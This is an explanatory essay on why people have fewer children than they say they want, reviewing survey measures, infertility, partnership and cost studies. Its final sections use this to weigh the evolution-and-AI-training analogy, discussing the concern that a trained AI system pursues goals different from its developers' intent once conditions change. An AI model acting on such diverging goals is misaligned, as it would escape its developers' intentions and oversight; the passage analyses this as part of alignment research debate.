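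This kind of adjustment makes the average gap look larger. Extra births cancel missing ones in the cohort measure, but in the number measure people have mostly raised their ideal to include the extra births, which leaves only the missing ones. Austrian answers show this effect, or something like it. Women born in the early 1970s wanted 1.95 children when they were 20 to 24, but Austrian women born in the 1970s named an ideal of 2.19 in their forties. The later question was about what they would have liked, not what they wanted at the time, which may also have raised the answer.

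In the ten countries, between 64% and 99% of childless women said they would ideally have had at least one child. The share was lowest in the Nordic countries and the United Kingdom, where more childless people seem content to have none. About three-quarters of people with one child or none had fewer than their ideal, whereas most parents of two or three had reached theirs. The two-child norm may partly explain this, because anyone who gives the usual answer of two and has one child counts as falling short.

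The another-child measure relies on the question about fertility desires that demographers generally consider most reliable, but it tends to understate the shortfall. A woman of 47 who knows she is very unlikely to conceive may say she wants no more children, even though she would have liked another. Casterline and Han therefore treat this measure as a lower limit on the true share and the number measure as an upper limit.

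A simpler approach is to ask people directly. In March 2025, Yeatman and a colleague surveyed 2,700 Americans aged 18 to 69, chosen to match the population by age, gender and income. They asked whether people wished they had had children or more children, with women under 45 and men under 55 answering about their lives so far. The wish was most common in the main childbearing years and less common at older ages, and many people, especially men, were unsure. The decline with age could mean that some people had the children they had been waiting for, or that others had come to accept having fewer. Yeatman concludes that people can report a shortfall without feeling much harmed by it.

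### Four results from one American survey

*The meaning and measurement of unrealised fertility* (Broussard, 2026) shows how much the choice of measure affects estimates of unrealised fertility in the United States. Three of its four estimates come from 2,715 women aged 40 to 49, interviewed between 2015 and 2019. The fourth compares women of the same generation in two rounds of the same national survey, at ages 20 to 24 in 1995 and 40 to 48 in 2015–2019.

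| What Broussard measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Share wanting two or more children at 20–24, minus the share who had two or more at 40–48 | 22.4% |
| Women who want a baby, or another one | 16.0% |
| Women who would be bothered "some" or "a great deal" if they had no more children | 8.1% |
| Women who intend to have a baby, or another one | 3.5% |

The highest figure, 22.4%, is the difference between the 89.2% of young women who in 1995 considered two or more children ideal for themselves and the 66.8% of their generation who had that many about twenty years later. This differs from the share of women who fell short, because it misses anyone who wanted three and had two, and because women who had more than they wanted offset those who had fewer. Among the ten invented women, all ten wanted two or more and seven had them, so the difference is 30%, although 40% fell short. Broussard suggests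 that 22.4% may be close to an upper limit, but Morgan and Rackin followed individual women born somewhat earlier and found that 35% fell short, so the true share can be higher.

The same method gives a gap of 13.5 percentage points for childlessness, since 97% of the young women wanted at least one child and 83.5% of their generation had one or more.

The 16% who wanted a baby include women who could no longer have one. Interviewers asked the women who could no longer have a baby whether they would want one "if it were possible", and 18.8% said yes, compared with 13.4% of the other women. Most had had surgery that made them sterile, and many already had children, so one might expect them to want another less often. Broussard thinks the hypothetical wording may have led them to state an ideal instead of a present wish. If so, the 13.4% also understates how many women would like a baby, because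 women in their forties who can still conceive know that it is difficult.

The 3.5% who intended to have a baby are a poor guide to lifetime shortfalls. The survey automatically counted sterile women as not intending to have a baby, and even among women who wanted one, only about one in five intended to have one. Yeatman and Smith-Greenaway point out that the number of children people intend to have eventually becomes the number they have, so a measure based on intentions would show no gap once women are old enough.

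The question about being bothered comes closest to measuring how strongly women wanted another child. Only 30.5% of the women who wanted a baby said that not having one would bother them some or a great deal. Even among those who intended to have one, the figure was 42.2%, so most of these women had only a mild wish for a baby. But women in the sample had two children on average, and many were thinking about a third or fourth. After adjustment for income, education and other characteristics, the odds of being bothered were 55% lower for each child a woman already had. These answers are therefore weak evidence of how women without children would feel.

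If 30.5% of the 16% who wanted a baby would be bothered, they make up about 5% of all the women. Another 3% or so, nearly two in five of those who would be bothered, had not said they wanted a baby. Some had probably answered "don't know", which Broussard counted as a no, and others may have stopped wanting a baby because they no longer thought it possible.

The choice of measure also affects who appears to have fallen short. Women with lower incomes were more likely to want another baby and had about twice the odds of being bothered if they did not have one, but they were not clearly more likely to intend one. Black women had about three times the odds of white women of intending to have another baby, but were no more likely to be bothered if they did not. A government deciding whom to help would therefore choose different people depending on whether it used intentions or regret.

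### Shortfalls in poorer countries

Women in poor countries also often have fewer children than they want, so the shortfall is not limited to wealthy countries where women have careers and marry late. Casterline and Han combined 252 surveys from 1986 to 2015, covering 78 countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Their sample was 295,854 women aged 44 to 48, almost all of whom had finished having children. The table gives the result for the median survey in each region.

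| Region | Ideal number above number of living children | Want another child |
|---|---|---|
| South Asia | 13% | 2% |
| West Asia and North Africa | 20% | 6% |
| Southeast Asia | 26% | 7% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 30% | 7% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 46% | 18% |

Women in these surveys typically had about six births. In sub-Saharan Africa nearly half still had fewer children than their ideal, a share at the top of the range that Lazzari and Beaujouan found in countries where women have fewer than two. Casterline and Han counted only living children, so some of these women fell short because a child had died. Far fewer women in rich countries fall short for this reason.

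Child deaths do not explain all of the gap. Yeatman and Smith-Greenaway used surveys of women aged 45 to 49 from 24 countries on four continents, and counted every child a woman had given birth to, including any who died. In three-quarters of the countries, more than 40% of the women had given birth to fewer children than they wanted. The share was almost 60% in Hong Kong, where the total fertility rate is below one, and nearly the same in Gabon, where the rate is 3.6. Nepal was the only country where the share was below 10%, and women there both wanted and had about two children on average. The share who fall short evidently does not depend in any simple way on how many children people have.

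In some countries in sub-Saharan Africa, women have more children on average than they want, so comparing averages shows no shortfall. Many women there still have fewer children than they want, but women who have considerably more than they want offset this in the average.

The results for poorer countries depend on the survey as well as the measure. Yeatman and Smith-Greenaway mention an online poll of people aged 50 to 88 in 14 countries, which the United Nations Population Fund published in 2025. In that poll, 19% of respondents in Nigeria and 40% in Indonesia had fewer children than they wanted, whereas Casterline and Han's regional figures would suggest a higher share in Nigeria than in Indonesia. The poll included men, and its Nigerian respondents were probably richer and more urban than most Nigerians.

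Casterline and Han also found that as birth rates fell within countries, the share of women in their mid-forties who still wanted another child went down, but the share with fewer children than their ideal showed no clear trend. They suggest that the number of children women wanted fell faster than the number they had, and that better contraception and health care may have helped women reach the number they wanted. They add that shortfalls could become more common again if the wanted number settles at a low level while births continue to fall.

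## Why people have fewer children than they wanted

People may have fewer children than they wanted because they plan fewer than they want, or because they have fewer than they plan. Yeatman and Smith-Greenaway argue that money, careers and relationships mostly affect how many children people plan, because people lower their plans when another child seems incompatible with the rest of their lives. Infertility mostly affects whether people can have the children they plan. The causes also overlap, since a woman who puts off having a child for ten years to build a career may then be unable to conceive.

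### Late starts and infertility

A woman who starts trying for a baby at 30 has about a 75% chance of conceiving within a year, according to *Knowledge about the impact of age on fertility*, compared with 66% at 35 and 44% at 40. Miscarriages also become more common, ending 16% of pregnancies up to age 30 and 27% at 40.

Habbema, Eijkemans and colleagues (2015), in *Realizing a desired family size*, calculated how late a couple can start and still have the family they want. They simulated 10,000 couples month by month from their first attempt to conceive. A woman's monthly chance of conceiving averages 23% in her twenties and then declines. The simulation includes miscarriage and permanent sterility, which affects 5% of women by age 35, 17% by 40 and 55% by 45. After a birth, couples wait an average of 15 months before trying again. In one version, couples who fail to conceive then have up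 to three cycles of IVF. The table gives the latest age at which the woman can start.

| Chance of having the desired family | One child | Two children | Three children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, without IVF | 32 | 27 | 23 |
| 90%, with IVF | 35 | 31 | 28 |
| 75%, without IVF | 37 | 34 | 31 |
| 75%, with IVF | 39 | 35 | 33 |
| 50%, without IVF | 41 | 38 | 35 |
| 50%, with IVF | 42 | 39 | 36 |

Habbema and colleagues chose the three chances to represent wishes of different strength. Couples who would do almost anything to have children should aim for 90%. Those who want children but would not go that far might accept 75%, and 50% would do for people who think a life without children is just as good. Changing most of the model's other assumptions hardly affected the ages. The main exception was sterility among young women. If it is more common than the model assumes, couples who want a 90%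 chance and reject IVF must start three or four years earlier.

Europeans have their first child at about 30 on average, so biological limits should prevent only a small minority of typical couples from having two children, at least if they are willing to use IVF. These limits are a bigger obstacle for people who start later. *A population-based survey on family intentions and fertility awareness* found that nearly a fifth of women and nearly a third of men surveyed in the United Kingdom and Denmark wanted their first child at 35 or older. Some may not know the risk. In an Australian sample with a median age of 31, only 28% knew that women's fertility declines markedly between 35 and 39, and more than four in five overestimated the chance of a baby from one cycle of IVF (*Influence of Anecdotes of IVF Success on Treatment Decision Making*). People who wait because they think they have plenty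 of time may want a child as much as those who start early.

Starting families later seems to have widened the gap between wanted and achieved family size in Austria. *Late fertility intentions increase over time in Austria* reports that women born in the 1950s had 1.78 children by their mid-thirties and wanted about a quarter of a child more on average. Women born between 1970 and 1974 had 1.42 and wanted about half a child more. The older group went on to have about two-fifths of the extra children they wanted, and the younger group about half. The gap still grew because the younger women had wanted more additional children in their mid-thirties.

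Lazzari and Beaujouan studied how often infertility leaves people with fewer children than their ideal. In their survey of people aged 42 to 50 in ten countries, 32% of women who had fewer children than their ideal said they had at some point tried for at least 12 months without a pregnancy, compared with 18% of other women. After adjustment for education and relationship history, childless women who had experienced infertility were 26 percentage points more likely to have fallen short of their ideal than childless women who had not. The difference was 17 points for childless men, 19 for women with one child and 12 for men with one child.

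Self-reported infertility can account for at most about a third of the women who fell short of their ideal family size. The true share is probably much lower, because many women who had trouble conceiving still reached their ideal. If women with a history of infertility had fallen short as often as other women, only about a tenth fewer women would have fallen short overall. Lazzari and Beaujouan add that people who could not conceive may keep a high ideal while people who fell short for other reasons lower theirs, which would exaggerate the role of infertility.

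Among childless women who would have liked a child, 68% reported never having spent a year trying to conceive. A few of these women may be infertile without knowing it, but for most, the obstacle came before any long attempt to conceive.

Granholm, Gauthier and Stulp (2025), in *Examining the relationships between education, coresidential unions, and the fertility gap*, used a simulation to estimate how much ageing contributes to the gap. They modelled the lives of Dutch women born between 1974 and 1984, who had 0.34 fewer children on average than they had intended. When they removed the age-related decline in the chance of conceiving before sterility and the age-related rise in miscarriages, the gap shrank by 0.11 children, or 31%.

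Fertility treatment recovers only some of these births. *Microsimulation reveals that medically assisted reproduction is unlikely to compensate* (Granholm, Cantineau and colleagues, 2026) uses a later version of the model and estimates that treatment adds 0.043 children per woman, about an eighth of the gap. Births after treatment come to 0.064 per woman, but about a third of those couples would have conceived anyway if they had kept trying. The simulated women had their first child at about 29. If they had moved in with a partner five years later, they would have had 0.16 fewer children on average, even if every infertile couple who still wanted a child had treatment.

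Fertility treatment seems to have a larger effect in Japan. According to a 2026 presentation by Lazzari, about one couple in five there has used it, and it narrows the gap between ideal and actual family size by about a third. This estimate compares family sizes with and without the births that followed treatment, so it probably includes some children couples would have had anyway.

### Partners

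The Dutch simulation also shows how much the gap depends on relationships. Granholm and colleagues changed one feature of the simulated women's lives at a time and recorded how much the gap of 0.34 shrank.

| Change to the simulated lives | Reduction in the gap | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| No unmarried couple living together separates | 0.18 | 53% |
| All couples who live together marry | 0.16 | 47% |
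| All women who separate or divorce find a new partner | 0.13 | 37% |
| Women first live with a partner at 15, nearly nine years earlier | 0.09 | 27% |
| Every woman lives with a partner at some point | 0.04 | 11% |
| No married couple divorces | 0.04 | 11% |

The shares add up to far more than 100% because the changes overlap. If no couple separated, for instance, fewer women would need a new partner. Separation matters more than divorce because it comes earlier. Women in the simulation first separated at 28 on average, about when they would have had a first child, and first divorced at nearly 36. Never living with a partner has a small effect because it applied to only 5% of the women. But if that share rose by five percentage points, the gap would widen by 0.08, more than it would with an equal change in separation, divorce, marriage or finding a new partner.

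In the simulation, the gap between wanted and achieved family size was 0.41 for highly educated women and 0.24 for women with little education. Most of the difference arose because highly educated women first lived with a partner about three years later and were less likely ever to do so.

These percentages do not measure causes. Women who badly want a family may be more likely to marry and stay married, and the model cannot represent this. Wages, housing costs and careers may still matter, even though the model comes close to the real Dutch gap without including them. It takes the age at which women move in with a partner from surveys, and some couples wait because they cannot find a flat or want to finish their training first.

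Lazzari and Beaujouan's survey also links shortfalls to relationship history, at least for women. Childless women who first lived with a partner after 35 were 17 percentage points more likely to have fallen short of their ideal than those who had done so by 25. Childless women who had separated and not found a new partner were 12 points more likely to have fallen short than those still with their first partner. Among childless men, relationship history made no clear difference.

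Partners also disagree about how many children to have. *Explaining uncertainty in women's fertility preferences*, a Dutch study, notes that couples often settle this by not having a child, or not having another. This can leave one partner with fewer children than they wanted even when both are free to choose. Suppose a third of people want one child, a third want two and a third want three, that they pair up at random, and that the partner who wants fewer always prevails. The average person wants two children, but the average couple has 1.56. Real couples are probably more alike than this, and some compromise or have unplanned children, so the effect is smaller.

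### Money, work and other goals

The best-known evidence about money comes from a YouGov poll of some 14,000 people in 14 countries, carried out for the United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA). UN News (2025) reported that 39% of respondents gave financial limitations as the main reason for having fewer children than they would like. Job insecurity and fear for the future, for instance because of war or climate change, came next. UNFPA (2025) concluded that economic and social barriers were stopping people from becoming parents, rather than a rejection of parenthood.

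The 39% figure is hard to interpret. According to UNFPA's *Fertility fallacy*, only about one in five people in the same poll expected to have fewer children than they wanted or, in a few cases, more. If so, 39% of all respondents cannot have fallen short mainly for lack of money. Either the figure refers to a smaller group, or it includes people for whom money was one consideration among several.

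In the 2025 survey of 2,700 Americans, Yeatman asked those with fewer children than they wanted to complete the sentence "I've had fewer children than I want because…" and offered 25 reasons, plus "other". Women aged 25 to 54 and men aged 55 and over most often said that they had not met the right partner. Men aged 45 to 54 most often said that their partner already had children, and women aged 55 and over that they got too old. Expense was not the top reason in any age group. It ranked third among women aged 25 to 44 and was in the top five for both sexes aged 55 and over, but not for younger men.

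The two surveys may differ so much because of how they divided up the answers. Yeatman listed cost, poor housing, lack of support and the burden of housework separately, so each ranks lower than a single answer about money would. The UNFPA poll also included poorer countries. Either list may have suggested reasons that people would not have thought of themselves. Broussard describes an American study that avoided this by asking women aged 25 to 45, in an open question, whether they would change anything about their past decisions on having children. Of these women, 14% described unfulfilled wishes and gave reasons including delays, infertility and miscarriage.

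Among Yeatman's respondents, men aged 35 to 44 most often said they had been focused on their career, while men under 25 most often said they did not want to lose their freedom. Having a child can hurt a career, especially a woman's. *The Impact of Women’s Opportunity Costs on Household Fertility Decisions*, a Chinese study, cites research showing that women may lose 5% to 30% of their earnings after a birth. Yeatman and Smith-Greenaway object to calling a focus on career simply a preference for work over children. They argue that many careers are compatible with having children but seem incompatible because childcare is expensive or women are expected to do most of the housework.

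If careers were the main cause of the gap, highly educated women should most often have fewer children than they wanted. Beaujouan and Berghammer found this pattern among women born in the early 1970s in most of the countries they studied, but Lazzari and Beaujouan, who used the ideals people stated in their forties, did not. In their data, a university education made no clear difference among women with one child or none, but it raised the probability of falling short by nine percentage points among women with two or more.

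### People who lower the number they want

Some of the gap comes from people who no longer want the children they once planned. Broussard cites an American study in which almost a third of women changed their ideal number within three years. The Dutch study of uncertainty suggests that these changes tend to be downward. Women were more certain about wanting small families than large ones, and more open to falling short of their preferred number than to exceeding it.

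It is difficult to tell people who changed their minds from people who gave up. In a 2024 American survey that Yeatman cites, 38% of childless people had wanted children at some point, and that group probably includes both.

One way to measure the gap is to use the ideal family sizes people state in their forties, as Lazzari and Beaujouan do. In an article for the Population Council, they explain that this filters out ordinary changes of mind. But it may also miss people who gave up under pressure and then persuaded themselves they had never much wanted another child.

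A second way to tell an obstacle from a change of mind is to compare desires with intentions. Broussard cites research on American women who had experienced infertility. They wanted a baby more than other women did and gave higher ideal numbers of children, but their intentions were lower. This pattern is expected when an obstacle stops people from having children they still want. When desire and intention fall together, a change of mind is more likely. The method works less well for obstacles that last for years, because someone who has been single since 30 may gradually stop wanting children.

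Yeatman asked people who had fewer children than they wanted whether this had reduced their long-term life satisfaction greatly, somewhat, or hardly at all. Those in the main childbearing years and those with one child reported the largest reductions, and people with one child were also the most likely to have had fewer than they wanted. A person who reports no loss may have changed their mind, or may have grieved at 40 and recovered by 60.

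### Blocked wishes and outweighed wishes

Infertility prevents couples from having a child they want. Lacking a partner usually does too, but a single woman can have a child with donated sperm, and a person who badly wants a family can accept a partner they like less. In the Netherlands, about 11% of births in 2022 were to women who were not living with a partner. Granholm and colleagues think that among older women such births are probably a sign of a strong desire for motherhood. Someone who remains childless because they never met "the right partner" may therefore want a child, but want a good relationship more.

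Careers, leisure and spending more on each child are different, because people give up another child for something else they want. Their wish for the child may still be strong and sincere, and Casterline and Han argue that giving up one preference for another can be a genuine loss. Late starts can result from competing wishes or from error. A couple who understand the risks and wait until 38 to try for two children accept a roughly even chance of not having both, which suggests that they want other things at least as much. A couple who wait because they overestimate how well IVF works have made a mistake.

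People who say another child is "too expensive" may lack the money or may prefer to spend it differently. Yeatman and Smith-Greenaway distinguish people who worry about feeding and housing a child from people who could do that but want to invest more in the child, or in the children they already have. For example, a family of four in a one-bedroom flat and a family who could afford a third child only by giving up private schools might choose the same answer in a poll. The first family can't afford the child they want, while the second cares more about how they bring their children up than about having another.

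Lottery wins and government payments to parents offer two ways to test how much money affects family size. The Swedish lottery study found that men who won large sums had more children but women who won did not. The Canadian province of Quebec paid families up to 8,000 Canadian dollars after a birth between 1988 and 1997, and the economist Kevin Milligan found that the payments had a strong effect on births. Spain paid 2,500 euros per birth from 2007. Libertad González and Sofia Trommlerová found that this benefit raised births by about 3% and that births fell by about 6% after the government withdrew it.

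These effects are real but small compared with the gap. In Spain, the 3% effect was about 0.04 children per woman, while Beaujouan and Berghammer found that Spanish women had at least 0.6 fewer children than their generation had wanted. The payment covered only a small part of what a child costs, so a much larger one might do more. Some of the extra births may also have been ones parents had planned for later. South Korea's government has spent more than 200 billion dollars since 2006 on programmes meant to raise the birth rate, but the total fertility rate fell from about 1.1 that year to 0.72 in 2023. It might have fallen further without the programmes, and the spending includes housing loans and other items only loosely connected with births.

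Subsidised fertility treatment also has limits. In the Dutch simulation, paying for six cycles of IVF instead of none adds about 0.05 children per woman, with most of the gain coming from the first few cycles. Granholm and colleagues also mention evidence from Israel, where IVF is free up to the age of 45, that free treatment may lead women to marry and have children later.

People who say a child is "too expensive" may mean that they cannot afford one, or that they could but are unsure it is worth the money. Even a large rise in births after a benefit is introduced would not show which meaning is more common, because the payment can lead either group to have a child. Comparing rich and poor families helps somewhat, since the poorest should respond most to a given sum if lack of money is the main obstacle.

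No study has estimated how much of the whole gap comes from people who couldn't have the children they wanted and how much comes from people who wanted other things more. In the ten-country survey, reported infertility is linked to between a tenth and a third of women's shortfalls. In the Dutch simulation, ageing accounts for about 30% of the gap. Relationships could account for half of the Dutch gap or more, but that estimate overlaps with ageing and includes people who preferred to stay single or to wait. The evidence on careers, leisure, housing and the wish to spend more on each child is mostly what people tell interviewers, which is not enough to determine whether these explain a tenth of the gap or half.

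## What the gap shows about evolved desires, and its use in arguments about AI

The gap between wanted and achieved family size can look like direct evidence that evolution gave people a desire for children. People in rich countries say they want about two children but have fewer. On this argument, their desire is therefore real but something stops them from satisfying it, so the desire must come from evolution.

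### The four steps

The first step of the argument depends on which question a survey asks. When asked for an ideal number of children, people usually say two, but young adults often plan to have fewer. Anyone who makes the argument therefore has to rely on stated ideals, which are the answers most likely to reflect a social norm.

The second step is the best supported. Estimates of the gap's size vary a lot, but in all 20 countries that Beaujouan and Berghammer compared, women had fewer children on average than their generation had wanted when young.

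The third step does not follow. Suppose three women each told an interviewer at 25 that they wanted two children, and each has one at 45. The first tried for years to have a second child and could not conceive. The second would have liked another but preferred to keep her job and her free evenings. The third said "two" because everyone did, and never thought about it again. All three count as one child short, but only the first met an obstacle she couldn't remove. The second had a real wish that was weaker than her other wants, and the third may never have wished for a second child. An answer with no wish behind it is even more likely to produce a gap than a sincere one, because it is easy to give and doesn't lead to births.

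The children people have on purpose, roughly one per woman in the United States, are better evidence than the gap that people really want children. In Nepal, women wanted about two children and had about two, and very few fell short, so people can want children even where there is almost no gap. The gap can also shrink without any more births if people lower the number they want.

The fourth step fails even if the want is real, because people sincerely want many things they did not evolve to want. The Efe men who walked for hours to earn tobacco wanted it badly. A wish for two children may be just as sincere, yet come from growing up among two-child families or from expecting to enjoy a baby.

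Low birth rates also do not prove that evolution gave people no wish for children. People may want children and still not have them, just as a dieter who skips dinner may still be hungry.

If people inherit a wish for children, it is much easier to override than hunger. When food became cheap, people ate more of it, but as countries grew rich, people had fewer children. In Bet On It's *Why Have Kids?*, Caplan reasons that selection should have made the demand for children as resilient as the demand for food. People would then have responded to prosperity by having a great many children, which the figures rule out.

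### Findings that would separate the readings

The three women stand for three readings of the gap, and each reading predicts something different.

| Reading | What it predicts | Findings so far |
|---|---|---|
| A real want that something blocks | Births rise when the obstacle goes, and people who fall short grieve | Women left childless in the Swedish fertility study took more drugs for depression and anxiety than mothers did, but self-reported infertility accounts for at most a third of women's shortfalls |
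| A real want too weak to beat others | Modest help changes few births, and people who fall short mind only a little | Spain's birth payment had a small effect, and most American women in their forties who wanted a baby would be little bothered not to have one |
| A stated want that repeats a norm | Answers follow other people's answers and predict little behaviour | The share of young Finnish women naming zero as their ideal rose sharply within about a decade, but Chinese women's stated wishes predicted who had a second child once the law allowed it |

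The Chinese finding is the best evidence against the third reading as a complete explanation. It is also a clear case of people being kept from having children they wanted, because the obstacle was a law and births followed when the government removed it.

Most obstacles are less clear than a law. When the obstacle is lack of money, the first two readings are hard to tell apart. A good test would give randomly chosen couples roughly the whole cost of raising a child and follow them until they had finished having children. The most informative result would be that births barely rose, because lack of money could then not be the main obstacle.

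It is harder to tell whether people who say they want children want them only weakly or are repeating a norm, because both predict few births and little regret. An experimenter could tell a random subset of childless people that many people their age want no children, ask everyone in the study how many they want, and count births ten years later. If the people who were told this said they wanted fewer children than the others did, but had just as many, then people had mostly been repeating a norm.

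People may also misreport why they stop having children. In a comment on So8res, Tekofsky suggests that many parents who say they prefer to invest more in fewer children lack the drive to have more, given what raising them now requires, and give the investment reason because people judge it less harshly. If so, surveys of reasons count some parents who only weakly want more children as parents who strongly want them but face an obstacle.

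None of these tests would show whether the want is inherited.

### Children as one more proxy

An inherited desire for children would refute the strong version of the "only proxies" claim, that evolution gave people no desire for children. It would not refute the weak version, that evolution gave them no desire for fitness itself.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander used the sex drive as an example of an evolved aim that has lost its connection with reproduction. In the same essay, he admitted to wanting children and asked how awkward that was for his argument. He answered "not very", because he felt no urge to donate to hundreds of sperm banks. He took the wish for children to be another proxy for reproduction, perhaps a little more robust than sex. He quotes the essay in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Dynomight On Sexy In-Laws*, a post mostly about why parents and children disagree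 over whom the children should marry.

Alexander then considers three possible origins for this other proxy. Evolution may have added a separate drive once mammals had more complex minds. The wish for children may be a by-product of the drive to protect children one already has. Or it may be cultural, because people see others having children and hear them speak well of it. These are close to the direct-want, sex-and-care and learned-want accounts, and Alexander does not choose between them.

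The gap isn't evidence for one of these accounts over the others either, because each can explain it. On the sex-and-care account, people name the usual number when asked how many children they want, but have as many as they expect to enjoy. On the learned-want account, they absorb a norm of two, and then work, rent or the lack of a partner stops them from reaching it. On the direct-want account, a modest inherited wish for children competes with stronger wishes. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely on the first than on the second. Someone who gave each account a one-in-three chance, and thought a gap 80% likely on each, would still give each a one-in-three chance after learning that the gap exists.

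### Natural selection as a stand-in for AI training

Writers on artificial intelligence care about this question because they face a similar one. Developers train an AI system by adjusting the numbers inside a neural network in a huge number of small steps, each of which slightly improves its score on some measure. Many researchers worry that the system will end up with aims that raised its score in training but differ from what the developers intended, and that the difference will show once circumstances change. They use human evolution as a precedent because natural selection has already produced one general intelligence. In this analogy, selection corresponds to training, fitness to the score, human motives to the trained system's aims, and contraception to conditions that differ from those in training.

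Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the comparison in an essay on the "sharp left turn", his term for a moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour does not. He writes that apes eat because they are hungry and mate because it feels good. When their descendants became able to reason about genes, they invented condoms rather than starting to eat and mate for the sake of their genes.

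In the 2022 essay on which Tekofsky commented, Soares grants that many people care a great deal about having children and about the children they have, but he sees no conflict between this and the claim that people do not pursue fitness. He asks whether parents would feel that almost everything of value was gone if their children somehow moved to bodies without genes. He also imagines an offer to kill a person and replace them with something that uses their atoms to spread their genes as effectively as possible, which someone who wanted only fitness would gladly accept.

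The second example works better than the first. One reader of So8res objected that the question about genomes seems irrelevant because fitness is not defined well enough to settle such a case. The Swiss survey also suggests that people care somewhat about relatedness. But hardly anyone would accept the second offer.

Tekofsky disagreed with Soares, having met people who make all their major decisions with the number and quality of their offspring in mind. Another commenter replied that such people are, as Tekofsky had admitted, a small minority. Ben Pace pointed out that a woman produces hundreds of thousands of eggs and that with current technology many women could have 50 to 100 children through surrogates. Tekofsky answered that the law and public hostility would make this risky.

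Rob Bensinger proposed a test that doesn't depend on technology. Since richer countries have lower birth rates, raising many poor children with few options might produce the most descendants. Parents who wanted descendants above all would at least feel tempted by this rather than recoil from it. Tekofsky eventually attributed part of the disagreement to different meanings of "optimizer". The exchange supports the weak version of the proxy claim, but it does not show how strong the wish for children is or where it comes from.

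Soares's second, more contested claim is that if an AI valued goodness only in the way that people value fitness, the future would not be very good. He argues that two similar aims can lead to very different actions when someone pursues them with enough power. Whether humans are an example of this depends on how far their aims have moved from fitness, and his critics disagree with him about that.

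### Arguments that humans stayed close to the target

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell judges evolution's success at alignment by how the species has done. He estimates that if a typical great ape species counts as a mild success, humans have done more than ten thousand times better. A real failure would be an intelligent species that stopped reproducing and died out, and archaeologists have found no ruins of one. On this view, the use of condoms matters little, because most individuals of many species leave no descendants.

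A commenter, TekhneMakre, replied that selection does not favor large populations. A gene could make its carriers reproduce slightly more than others, but also make every member of the species, carrier or not, reproduce slightly less for each copy in existence. Such a gene spreads to everyone, even if the species dies out as a result. A gene with the opposite effects disappears, although it would have made the species more numerous. Cannell answered that selection also acts between groups, which limits such genes. TekhneMakre thought that nearly all selection happens within species, which is the more usual view among biologists.

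The missing ruins are also weak evidence. As another reader noted, intelligent species may be so rare that there were none to leave any.

Cannell and TekhneMakre continued the argument in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). Cannell argued that human brains have shaped the world to suit human desires for about ten thousand years, and that because the population grew enormously in that time, any mismatch between those desires and fitness must have been small. TekhneMakre replied that people develop technology because it helps with almost any aim, which also produced more copies of their DNA. To learn what people want, TekhneMakre argued, one should look at what they do when they no longer need to do it for some other purpose.

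Population history supports TekhneMakre on this point. World population grew fastest after death rates fell, and in many countries couples then began having fewer children. A large population is mostly a sign that children survive, and is weak evidence of how much anyone wanted them.

Another of Cannell's readers said that humans care about fitness to a middling degree. If they cared far less, nobody might mind whether they had biological children, and if they cared far more, men would spend their life savings for the chance to donate sperm.

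Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, defended a similar conclusion in 2023 by defining the target differently. Grace argued that natural selection, in its broadest sense, favours whatever comes into existence and lasts, including ideas and tools. Grace granted that if people cared about their genes, families in a rich age would have fifty children, but argued that humanity may well spread to other galaxies and last a very long time, which would be a striking success by the broader standard.

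Commenters raised three objections. The first was that natural selection favours relative success within a population, even when this drives the whole population to extinction. The second was that survival is useful for almost any aim, so it is unsurprising that people want it. The third was that AI systems that matched their training only in this sense would be very good at continuing to exist, which is not what people worried about AI hope for. The third matters most for the comparison, because Grace's standard no longer depends on whether people want children.

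*The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* relies on the wish for children more directly. It notes that couples who could keep having sex without conceiving give up contraception because they find children fun and meaningful, and that many undergo IVF. A reader replied that birth rates in such groups are often below replacement, and that in evolutionary terms a rate just under two still leads to extinction, only more slowly than a rate of zero.

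The reply's arithmetic is right, but the speed of the decline matters. At the American fertility rate of 1.57, each generation is about three-quarters the size of the one before, so about a twentieth of the population would remain after ten generations, or some 300 years. With no births at all, everyone would be gone within a lifetime. Over three centuries, customs could change and selection could strengthen an inherited wish for children, though perhaps only partly.

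### Status, parenting and invented scores

Eli Tyre, a critic of Soares, argues in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* that evolution could give people more than a liking for things close to the senses, such as sweetness or smooth skin. People pursue status, which is abstract, through careers lasting decades and marks of prestige that differ between cultures. Some work hard for the respect of an internet forum whose members they will never see. By contrast, Tyre notes, a man who learns that an attractive woman is infertile finds her no less attractive.

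If Tyre is right, the direct-want account has one less difficulty. A child who doesn't exist yet can't be seen or smelled, but neither can a reputation, so selection may have been able to produce a wish for a child, though this doesn't show that it did. Tyre also admits that the argument may have defined "status" after the fact as whatever people turned out to pursue. A commenter argued that long-term planning is common, including around having children, but that an aim matching some independently defined target is rare.

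In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, the blogger Dynomight, inspired by Tyre, asks separately how well evolution broke fitness down into simpler subgoals and how well it got people to pursue them. Dynomight takes seven subgoals from a 2010 list by psychologists and scores how strongly modern people still pursue each one, where 10 means as strongly as their ancestors did. Dynomight acknowledges that the scores are made up.

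| Subgoal | Dynomight's invented score |
|---|---|
| Status | 10 |
| Immediate physical needs | 9.5 |
| Self-protection | 9 |
| Finding a mate | 8 |
| Keeping a mate | 8 |
| Parenting | 7 |
| Friends and family | 6 |

The average is 8.2, which Dynomight finds remarkably high. Parenting gets a 7 because people freeze eggs, go through difficult fertility treatment and adopt at great cost, but birth rates keep falling. A different score for parenting would barely change the average, which would be 7.8 with a 4 and 8.6 with a 10.

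Dynomight describes the parenting subgoal as nurturing cute things, but justifies its score with reasons about having children in the first place. On the sex-and-care account, nurturing might deserve a 9 or 10, since there is little sign that parents love their babies less than their ancestors did, and a wish for future children would not be on the list at all. Dynomight also argues that a subgoal people still pursue is evidence that evolution succeeded in instilling it, whereas one they neglect proves little, because selection may never have favoured it strongly. By that rule, the three points missing from parenting don't show that selection favoured a strong wish for children but failed to produce one.

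Dynomight draws two opposite conclusions from the exercise. The breakdown into subgoals failed, because the best way to spread one's genes today is to donate sperm or eggs, and none of the subgoals makes people want to do that. On the other hand, people could have stopped having babies once they invented birth control, and the real world is very far from that. Dynomight believes that most people in the West could have more children if they cared more about parenting. This explanation assumes that the desire for children is too weak, and it leaves out people who couldn't conceive or find a partner.

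### The wish for children in the 2025 book

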